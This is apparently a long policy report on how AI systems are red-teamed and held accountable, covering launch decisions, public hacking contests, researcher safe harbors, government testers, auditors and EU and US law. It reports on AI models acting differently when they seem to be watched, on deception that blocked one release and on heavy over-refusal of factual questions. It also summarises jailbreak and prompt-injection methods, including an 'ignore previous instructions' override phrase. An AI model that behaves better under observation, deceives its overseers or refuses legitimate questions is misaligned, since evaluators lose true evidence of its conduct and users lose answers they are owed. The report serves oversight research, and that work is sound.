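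OpenAI's managers used their discretion to launch the GPT-4o update in April 2025 despite testers' unease, and to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra 17 months later. The evidence against Astra was stronger because the model had done badly on tests. OpenAI had also promised after the GPT-4o episode that deception could block a launch. But it cancelled Astra two months after the Hugging Face disclosure, while under intense scrutiny, and outsiders can't separate the effects of these influences. A better test of the promise will be whether OpenAI holds back a promising model that fails testing when the press is paying less attention.

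It isn't clear how much a rule fixed in advance determined the decision. The 2025 promise had made deception a possible reason to block a launch, but a promise to consider deception is weaker than a fixed threshold for passing. Jain's comparison with the previous model suggests a simple rule against releasing any model that behaves worse than the one it replaces. That rule would be easy to check, but it would let a developer with a poor model release another just as bad.

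OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 is a better example of a rule affecting a company's decisions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes growing concern to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that an upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had already defined that level in its Preparedness Framework and promised stronger safeguards during development for any model that reached it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework at the same time. An accident may be a good reason to revise a rule, but a company that does so while a model is approaching the limit can also make the rule easier to comply with.

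These cases are not a representative sample. The public may never hear about a flaw that engineers fix before launch, or about a tester whom managers overrule if nothing bad follows. Journalists also watch OpenAI more closely than they watch most developers, and it has published more about its failures than many, so its presence in four of the five cases doesn't show that it handles findings worse than others do. The cases show that warnings can fail at several points and that a company can stop a release, but not how often either happens.

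### Who can stop a release?

There is no public evidence in any of the five cases that a tester could block a launch without management's agreement. Jones could only recommend a withdrawal, and the experts who doubted GPT-4o could only say they were uneasy. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends which safeguards an advanced model needs before release. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Jain explained publicly why GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short, but that doesn't establish who had the power to cancel it.

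Leaving the final decision with executives lets them weigh a tester's finding against other evidence, whereas if every tester had a veto, one mistaken result could hold up a useful product. But executives also answer for revenue and launch dates, as the two employees who emailed them discovered. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company confirmed the cancellation, argues that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of this kind on their most advanced models. Companies would then have to face the question earlier, before they had announced a date or spent most of the money, but somebody would still have to judge whether the documentation was good enough.

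Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for dangerous tests, the activity stops unless someone can show that the alarm is false. A similar rule for launches would delay a release until any serious finding was resolved or a named executive accepted the risk in writing. The company would still make the decision, but a board member or regulator reviewing it later would know whom to question.

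## Can outsiders test the systems and publish what they find?

A company's own testers rarely decide whether the public hears about a flaw. Outsiders may be freer to disclose flaws, but they first need access to the system, which they can get in five main ways.

| Route | Access | Pay | Publication | Who chooses the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company invitation | Often before release, sometimes with safeguards off | Usually a fee | Usually limited by a confidentiality agreement | Mainly the company |
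| Bug bounty | Usually the released product | A reward for each accepted flaw | Under the company's rules | The company, which decides what counts |
| Government institute | Before and after release, by agreement | Public funds | Selected findings, often after launch | The institute, within its agreement with the company |
| Public event | Whatever models the companies supply | Prizes, or nothing | Under the organizers' agreement with the companies | The organizers, or sometimes the participants |
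| Testing without permission | The public product, or a model anyone can download | None | The researcher decides, at some legal risk | The researcher |

Better access usually comes with tighter limits on publication. OpenAI's guide to external red-teaming, for example, lets the company choose the first areas to test and treats disclosure as optional. OpenAI's 2025 bounty for ChatGPT agent offered $25,000 for one method of getting the agent to answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. The company set the questions, chose the participants and required them to sign a confidentiality agreement. A researcher with an ordinary account can ask anything and publish the results, but sees only what a customer sees and may lose the account.

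### The contest at DEF CON

The public contest at DEF CON in August 2023 nearly didn't happen. Sven Cattell, the founder of AI Village, which hosts AI events at the conference, had begun planning it a year earlier. According to AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, companies lost interest after ChatGPT launched, because users were publicizing its embarrassing replies and the organizers seemed likely to do the same. The organizers canceled the contest in January 2023, but a successful trial with college students and support from the White House revived it.

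The companies agreed to take part on the condition that the models would be anonymous and the organizers would wait six months before disclosing what participants had found. "We have agreements that are more constraining than I'd like," Cattell said at the event, according to CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*.

Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with eight models. They chose from 21 challenges, such as getting a model to invent a mountain range, claim to be human, or give false information about citizens' rights. When participants thought they had succeeded, they submitted the conversation for grading. The organizers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, record 6,384 submissions, of which graders accepted 2,702. That is 42%, although the slides give the rate as 45.39%. Many people may have found the same flaw, so the number of accepted conversations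 doesn't show how many separate flaws they found.

Grading was partly a matter of opinion. One participant got a model to generate a claim that doctors have more value than other professions, and CyberScoop reported that the judges disagreed about whether this met the challenge, which was to get a model to rank one group of people above another. At a rehearsal at Howard University, Cattell had found submissions he couldn't grade because he lacked the cultural background.

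The organizers' report appeared in April 2024, eight months after the event. The Washington Post's *Hackers Competed To Uncover AI Chatbots’ Weaknesses. Here’s What They Found* (2024) gives success rates of 76% for submissions with faulty math and 61% for invented geography, but only 20% for those that tried to make a model excuse human rights violations. Telling a chatbot to ignore its previous instructions, a well-known trick, failed in all 580 attempts. Asking a question with a false premise worked much better. Qatar is not a significant iron producer, but when a participant asked how the world economy was affected by Qatar being the biggest one, a chatbot described the country's large reserves of ore.

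This was useful to learn because ordinary users often make false assumptions without meaning to attack anything. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, who helped organize the contest, concluded that companies and regulators should worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots that confirm people's mistakes. But the percentages don't show how often users encounter such errors, since participants were trying to cause them and submitted only the conversations they thought had worked.

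### What became of the findings

The organizers also released the conversations to other researchers but did not identify the company behind each model. According to the report's summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), some companies supplied research models that had little safety training, while others supplied systems with extra layers of protection. An average across such different systems reveals little about any one of them. Employees of Google and Cohere, which both had models in the contest, were among the report's authors, and the participating companies could review it before publication. The authors state that they did the analysis independently.

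Michigan Public reported that companies said they would use the data to make their systems safer. Outsiders don't know which model gave which reply, so they can't check whether a model's successor still makes the same mistake, or trace a repair to the contest. The public learned something about chatbots in general, but no company had to explain a flaw in its own model. In 2025 AI Village acknowledged that its events had produced findings in formats that were difficult for developers to use at scale.

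The fixed challenges also limited what participants could discover, because nobody would have written a challenge for a failure they didn't know could happen. At the previous year's conference, Cattell had set up some image generators and let people experiment freely. One visitor who was checking for bias typed "good nurses" and accidentally got sexual images. Cattell considers this the clearest example of the technology's biggest risk, that a model may do something harmful in response to an innocent request.

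Carlos Moreno, who runs a cultural nonprofit in Tulsa, found a similar problem in 2023 when he asked a model about William H. Murray, an early Oklahoma politician. The reply praised Murray's supposed support for Native Americans but left out his part in passing racist laws. Moreno worried that students would learn a distorted history. The closest challenge asked for false information about a political figure, which doesn't quite cover a misleading omission.

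Participants could still invent new attack methods, and one challenge asked them to get any harmful response without using the techniques on a handout. But a list influences where people look. An industry practitioner told Singh and colleagues that testers with a list of known harms tend to fall back on it, even when they are free to go beyond it. At DEF CON, participants had 2,350 conversations for the hidden credit card number challenge and 191 for the challenge on unequal treatment of minority and majority groups.

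Cattell chose fixed challenges because they let beginners and experts work at their own level and helped keep the content suitable for the many teenagers who attend. Fixed challenges also ensure that somebody tests each known harm, which an open invitation does not.

### An open-ended contest

The organizers tried a different approach in August 2024. The Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit, supplied its language model OLMo and a model card describing what the model was supposed to do. Participants could report any behavior that violated the card. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) notes that the standard of proof was higher than the year before, because participants had to show that their prompts were statistically likely to produce bad output.

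*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the results from the judges' perspective. The 495 participants filed 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available. Most reports failed the first check, usually because they showed a single bad reply instead of a systematic flaw. The judges introduced $50 awards for interesting single prompts, compared with $500 for systematic flaws, but people began mass-producing jailbreaks to win the smaller award. After the first day, jailbreaks no longer qualified for it. One security engineer, frustrated at first, learned to collect stronger evidence and won $2,350.

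At this event, a finding did lead to a documented change. A participant with a background in policy research noticed that the card's broad claims seemed to include legal advice, then showed OLMo giving it, sometimes with invented information. The judges changed the card during the event to rule out legal advice.

However, they changed only the model card. McGregor and colleagues believe the new wording makes harm from responsible users much less likely, but someone who never reads the card will get the same bad advice as before. The organizers had also deliberately written claims the model couldn't meet, so violations were easier to find than they would be for a cautious commercial product. If companies adopted this standard, they could avoid many flaw reports by promising very little.

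The judges came from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, so the developer was largely judging its own model. Volunteers helped participants argue their cases, and participants could talk to the judges in person. This was closer to Bovens's idea of accountability than the 2023 contest, because an outsider could question the developer and get an answer. It also took a lot of work, since each report needed something like a small peer review. For its 2025 event, the group planned to pay people for finding errors in the tests themselves, according to AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3*.

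### Protected or put to work?

Companies benefit from such events. Michael Sellitto, a policy official at Anthropic, told CyberScoop at the 2023 contest that a company can't red-team at scale by itself. The prizes were three graphics processors worth $4,500 each, an average of about $6 per participant, though the organizers also flew in 220 students from 18 states.

Singh and colleagues ask whether these exercises protect the public or use it as a resource. Zuri, a community college student who took part at DEF CON, valued the chance to make AI development fairer, but worried that companies looked good for listening to communities when "they're just harvesting data". Another participant, at an event in Tulsa, thought most people in the room were beginners and compared the experience to giving caviar to a baby.

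The paid consultants among the interviewees also complained that organizations rarely told them what had been fixed. One learned only that the developers might use his team's prompts to update their safety filters. Singh and colleagues also point out that members of the public usually test systems after companies have built them, with no say in what gets built.

A few interviews can't show how many participants felt exploited. But one of the two organizations behind the study helped host the DEF CON contest, so this criticism doesn't come from opponents of public events.

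The organizers mainly argue that the people who build a technology shouldn't be the only ones to define and test its safety. Chowdhury told The Washington Post that public exercises capture a wider range of perspectives than a professional red team. At DEF CON, for example, Andreas Haupt, a doctoral student from Germany, found that models stated false information more confidently in German than in English. Cattell also wanted to bring newcomers into a field with few experts. One participant said many of her peers planned to work on generative AI when they returned to college.

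Participants can learn from these events even though the events also use their labor. Whether the arrangement is fair depends partly on what they receive in return, including an account of what the company did with their findings. Prize money has grown, and Gray Swan, a company that runs attack competitions, reported a total of $171,800 for a challenge sponsored by AISI and several leading developers. Companies have been slower to improve what they disclose about repairs. Tech Policy Press' *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI Safety* criticizes OpenAI for revealing too little about how it acts on what red teams find.

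### Testing without permission

An independent researcher can avoid the organizers' agreements by testing a public chatbot alone. But most large developers' terms of service prohibit jailbreaks and other requests needed for safety testing. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper who had shown that its image generator copied existing work.

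Researchers also worry about lawsuits. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorization. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows suits against people who get around technical protections on copyrighted work. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but this doesn't prevent a company from suing. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* adds that research on AI safety and trustworthiness lacks protection comparable to that for traditional security research.

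The evidence is stronger for suspensions than for lawsuits. Most of the legal threats that Longpre and colleagues cite involved traditional security or social media. Their closest AI example is OpenAI's claim, in its defense against a copyright suit, that The New York Times had hacked its model. But researchers can be deterred without being sued. In discussions among the authors and their colleagues, researchers described choosing milder attacks or sharing findings only with close contacts. All of them had gone ahead with their research, so the discussions left out anyone who had given up.

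Longpre and colleagues propose that companies make two promises. The first is a legal safe harbor, under which a company wouldn't sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith.

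The second promise is a technical safe harbor, which protects researchers' accounts. Universities or nonprofits could vet researchers and give them access, taking responsibility for any misuse. Or a company could run a transparent appeals process and restore any researcher accounts it had suspended unfairly.

Criminals could pose as researchers, but Longpre and colleagues reply that the legal protection would depend on what people did, so anyone who used a flaw to cause harm would lose it. This works for lawsuits, because a company can decide whether to sue after seeing what someone did. It works less well for account suspensions, because a company that receives a dangerous request can't yet know what the sender will do with the answer. Vetting researchers in advance handles this problem better than appeals do. A company's promise not to sue or suspend researchers can't protect them from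 criminal prosecution, so testers would still have needed a change in the law to exempt them from Britain's ban on generating abuse images.

### Who has adopted the proposals?

Longpre and colleagues compared seven companies in March 2024 and gave only Cohere full credit for a safe harbor. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta received partial credit, and Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith. OpenAI had extended its protection to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the safe harbor proposal. This is the clearest case of a company changing its rules in response to the proposal, though the new terms left it somewhat unclear which activities they covered.

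In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for companies, introduced a standard agreement that organizations can use to authorize good-faith AI research, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). CyberScoop reports that the agreement builds on the Justice Department's policy and covers research into unintended behavior as well as security flaws. A common text could spare researchers from interpreting each company's rules, but it protects them only when they test the systems of companies that have adopted it. HackerOne has a commercial interest in more testing.

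Permission to test doesn't ensure that anyone acts on the results. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and a larger group of researchers proposed a system for reporting flaws, with three parts:

- Researchers would submit standardized reports that help a company reproduce each flaw and judge its importance.
- Companies would run disclosure programs that cover a wide range of flaws and include a legal safe harbor.
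- A shared system would pass each report to everyone it affected.

The third part matters because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, and a researcher may now have to contact each developer separately. Under coordinated disclosure, as security researchers practice it, the finder tells the developers first and publishes after they have had time to fix the flaw.

Developers have adopted parts of these proposals. OpenAI and Anthropic pay bounties for some jailbreaks, and the Allen Institute's 2024 event tested an earlier plan for coordinated flaw disclosure. But bounties are narrower than the proposed programs because the company chooses which flaws qualify, and none of these steps requires a developer to warn its competitors. Singh and colleagues also warn that companies might respond to mandatory publication by running easier or fewer tests.

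### Government testers

Government institutes have had some of the best access of any outsiders. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. That autumn it worked with its British counterpart, now AISI, to test an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before their launches. The two institutes examined the models' abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development.

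The institutes published their findings on Claude in November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic released it. The US team reported that publicly known jailbreaks could routinely get around the model's safeguards. The findings were useful to customers, but they came out too late to help anyone decide whether the model should go on sale.

Some government findings have led to quick repairs. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent. An attacker could have combined them with another technique to take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day. The link between finding and repair is much clearer here than in anything from the 2023 contest, although the public learned of it from the company.

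Neither institute could use these arrangements to delay a release. The companies had agreed to the tests voluntarily, and AISI said in 2024 that it was not a regulator. A company can also withdraw access, as Anthropic did temporarily in 2026 when it paused outside cybersecurity tests.

Government testers can publicly contradict a company, as AISI did over Claude Mythos 5. But publicly funded findings aren't always published. NIST, for example, hasn't released the report on its 2024 exercise.

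### Companies testing each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. Both published their results that August.

Both companies reported unflattering results. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated misuse than its own models did, but that OpenAI's o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 in many of its tests. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, which kept their errors down but made them less useful.

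A competitor has the skill to find flaws and a commercial reason to publicize them. But when two companies test each other's models, each knows the other will also publish results, which could encourage both to be gentle. Each company chose its own tests, so readers can't use the results to compare the two fairly. The models were already on sale, so the exchange couldn't have delayed a launch, and either company could refuse to repeat it.

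## What do outside auditors and legal duties add to voluntary testing?

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised, among other things, to have outsiders check whether their safety controls work. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers in the two-page document:

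- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
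- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

The accord creates no legal requirements and sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The 2023 commitments had the same weakness, and nobody was responsible for monitoring them.

The accord originally had no deadlines either, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House published some on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company can meet the December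 deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract. The dates are still useful because from January anyone can ask each company who its auditor is.

Oddly, a company must hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards that the auditor would presumably check. If the auditor helps write those standards, it will later be judging its own work.

### What an auditor needs

A red team attacks a bank's AI assistant, while an auditor checks whether the bank runs such tests regularly, whether anyone stopped one early, and whether the engineers fixed the problems the testers found. The auditor may also run some attacks to check the bank's results. To do this well, an auditor needs criteria for judging the company, access to its systems and staff, independence from the company, and a reader who can act on the report.

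Avani Desai heads Schellman, which sells assessments of AI systems. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) welcomes the accord but objects that it doesn't define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. An evaluator could also agree to a narrow scope and issue a favorable report, which customers might mistake for approval of the whole system. Desai wants assessors to use defined criteria, explain their methods and state what they left out.

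Her firm would benefit from stricter rules, and so would A-LIGN, where another auditor, Patrick Sullivan, works. Sullivan's commentary on the accord, *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. The argument is sound despite this interest, because when the client chooses the auditor and no rule sets a minimum standard, the cheapest way to get a clean report is to hire someone who won't look very hard.

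*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that outside evaluators often get limited access to a model, limited information and little time, which makes their evaluations less rigorous. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an auditor with a million documents can get as little done as one with none: "These auditors need access to people, primarily." An engineer can tell an auditor in five minutes which test the managers canceled, which the files may not mention.

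Anthropic has publicly gone further than other AI companies in opening itself to outside evaluators. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of a company's own risk teams. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive such access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, but that evaluators can examine that information and publish their evidence and conclusions.

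Even with an employee's access, an auditor may not see how a model treats ordinary users. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported that leading models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to users who seemed to work for AI companies. An auditor who works from an employee's account could therefore get slightly better behavior than the public does. Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko that newer models' written reasoning no longer shows when they have identified the user. Chiodo would sample a model's behavior when nothing indicates to it that it is being observed. Steinhardt doubts this is enough, because samples of past conversations don't help evaluators anticipate new problems.

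### Independence from the client

Anthropic's criteria for an independent evaluator exclude anyone who holds equity in the company or depends on it financially or operationally. Other, less obvious conflicts are harder to avoid. Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude models to business customers. Desai wants assessors to disclose such relationships, and how they will manage them, before they begin work.

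Friendship can also weaken an auditor's judgment. Chiodo told Krywko that evaluators with a desk and a badge at the company go for drinks with the staff on Fridays and then find it hard to criticize people they like. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". But auditors who keep their distance will learn less from the staff. Companies could reduce the risk by changing evaluators every year or two, although there may not be enough qualified people. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can check the work done in that role.

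The dispute over publication is sharper. Amodei's proposal lets Anthropic remove material that is proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive, but not findings that are merely unfavorable. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves this right at the outset has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects commercial and political interests to decide what gets removed. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, also questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

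Chiodo goes too far, because publishing a working attack on a model would put the public at risk. But when a company removes material from a report, readers can't tell whether it was dangerous or just embarrassing. An evaluator could help by stating how much the company removed and whether the missing material would change the conclusion. Someone outside the company could settle disagreements about what to remove.

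Under the accord, the auditor's report goes to the independent board committee. The committee is a forum in Bovens's sense because directors can question executives and dismiss them. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about monitoring might have had more effect if the board had received an auditor's report. But directors answer to shareholders, who also lose money when a launch is late. The accord, as Mascellino describes it, doesn't require a company to show the report to the public, its customers or the government.

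Campaigners often cite financial auditing as the model. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* argues that accounting firms risk their reputations, citing Arthur Andersen, which approved the accounts of the energy company Enron and collapsed after the fraud came to light. The example also shows the limits of reputation, because Andersen approved the accounts despite having a great deal to lose. Congress responded in 2002 by restricting the consulting work that accounting firms can sell to companies they audit and by creating a board to inspect the auditors, but no such board inspects AI auditors.

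### Is the accord better than nothing?

The accord's supporters include Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who called it "a start", according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball), and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who said that safety and innovation don't conflict. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the agreement in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though one that leaves questions about governing the most advanced AI unanswered.

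Speed is a good argument for the accord. The companies signed it about ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, while Congress was deadlocked. A voluntary agreement is also easier to revise than a law if a testing method stops working. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord leaves open whether its measures will become law. TIBER-EU, the European framework for testing banks, went from an optional method to a legal requirement in much the same way.

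Critics reply that companies face no consequences for breaking their word. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wants robust legal liability and regulation instead. Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misuse AI, but that is a different problem from a developer skipping its audit.

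The accord might still have some legal force. American law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and the FTC has used this rule against companies that broke their own privacy promises. A company that advertised an independent audit it never commissioned could face a similar case. The risk would be much lower for one that commissioned a superficial audit, since the accord doesn't define an adequate one.

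The government has also put some pressure on the companies. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers in October to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Officials from the task force then met the companies to agree on the December and January deadlines. No group of officials asked the signatories of the 2023 commitments for dates. But this kind of pressure depends on who holds office and what else they want from the companies.

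### An industry standards body

A shared organization could supply some of the missing criteria. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating an industry body to test advanced models before release, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea came from a July 2026 essay in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that oversees brokerage firms.

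A single body could run the same tests on every company's models, with the same judge and number of tries, so the results would be comparable, unlike companies' own figures. It could also employ specialists whom no single customer could afford. Elon Musk has suggested a less formal arrangement in which leading American and Chinese developers test each other's models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models already on sale.

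FINRA would be hard to copy because it relies on federal law. It can fine brokers or bar them from the business, and most firms that sell securities to the public are legally required to belong to it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises its work. Without the membership requirement, a firm that disliked a ruling could leave. A voluntary AI body could lose its largest members the same way, and it would probably need their fees.

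Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change companies' behavior. She wants standards of measurement, a way to tell outsiders about failed safety checks, a duty to fix deficiencies and a clear division of responsibilities. Without these, she warned, evaluation could become "a checkbox exercise".

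The *FRONTIER Act* (Obernolte, 2026), a bipartisan House of Representatives bill from July 2026, would require the leading developers to admit outside evaluators to their development process. OpenAI supports the bill, which has not become law. A developer that already works with such evaluators has a commercial reason to support it, because competitors would then have to bear the same cost.

### What European law requires

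*Article 55* of the EU AI Act already requires adversarial testing of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable or so widely used that their failures could harm society on a large scale. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must evaluate the model with standardized, state-of-the-art methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to identify and reduce systemic risks. The EU amended other parts of the act in 2026, but this article has not changed.

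Article 55 requires companies to test their models and keep a record of the tests, whatever they have promised. But it covers few companies and only some of the ways AI can fail. A bank that builds an assistant on another company's model normally has no duty under Article 55. The model's developer may have to test whether the model could help someone make a weapon, but not whether the bank's assistant will pay the wrong person.

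Article 55 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify how to test, so developers can rely on the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. Under the Act, a company that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

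The Code lists red-teaming among the methods a signatory may use to evaluate a model. It also requires independent external evaluators unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or the company has made reasonable efforts to find qualified evaluators and failed (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The second exception is understandable when experts are scarce, but it gives a company little reason to offer evaluators attractive terms.

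Evaluators are also entitled to adequate access, which can include a model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, much more than an ordinary customer gets. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't specify what "appropriate" access means in practice. A company and its evaluator could disagree about this for weeks as the launch date approached.

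The results go mainly to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Signatories of the Code send it a report on each model's risks and safeguards around the time of release. The law protects the confidentiality of what regulators receive, including trade secrets. Under the Code, the public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk. European law therefore does more to make companies answer to a regulator than to inform the public.

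Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's *Article 101* page. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million. A company can also be fined for supplying misleading information or refusing to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation. The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which no red team, voluntary auditor or government institute described so far can do.

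The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, explains that the AI Office can enforce them only from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for models already on the market in August 2025. As of December 2026, the Commission has therefore been able to penalize developers of new models for about four months.

### What American states require

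California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large AI developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. Before they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarizes their risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played in them. The law's main duties have applied since January 2026 to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

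The law doesn't set a list of tests or require red-teaming by name. It requires a company to disclose whether outsiders took part, but the company can report that they had only a small role. A company's duty to test therefore comes mostly from its own framework, so promising more exposes it to more legal risk. The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's missing risk tiers, for example, depended on OpenAI having written those tiers into its framework.

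The state also receives information that the public doesn't. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They may remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 26 minutes, so the fine matters less than the bad publicity and the attorney general's scrutiny.

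SB 53 also protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The protection covers staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents, which would include many red-teamers. It would have done little for Shane Jones, because he tested Microsoft's image generator in his spare time and the pictures he found, though disturbing, did not pose a catastrophic danger.

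*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with 13 authors, explains the thinking behind the California law. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the claims. The law is also meant to produce evidence for better rules later. California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks must be and which incidents to prioritize, and according to the report, it also needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. The pool of experts is small. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, another now works for the Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

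New York's RAISE Act follows the California model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and after later amendments it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which has long examined banks.

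Illinois's SB 315 requires developers of the most advanced models to have an independent third party audit them every year, according to Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that helped word the bill. The California and New York laws don't include this requirement. The Illinois law also covers the auditors' access, how long companies keep the results and what they publish.

Illinois has required audits before any state has finished deciding who is qualified to perform them. California's SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards for verification organizations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering audits. Virginia's HB 797 directs a commission to recommend a licensing system, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

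| Rule | Duty to test | Outside assessment | Publication | Duty to follow own policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (voluntary) | Monitor capabilities and behavior | An auditor or evaluator, undefined | None | Promised, with review by a board committee |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, including adversarial tests | Not required by this article | None | Not addressed in this article |
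| EU Code of Practice (optional) | Yes, with a choice of methods | Yes, with two exceptions | Summaries, where necessary | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Mostly what the company's framework promises | Disclose how far outsiders took part | Framework, and a report on each new model | Yes |
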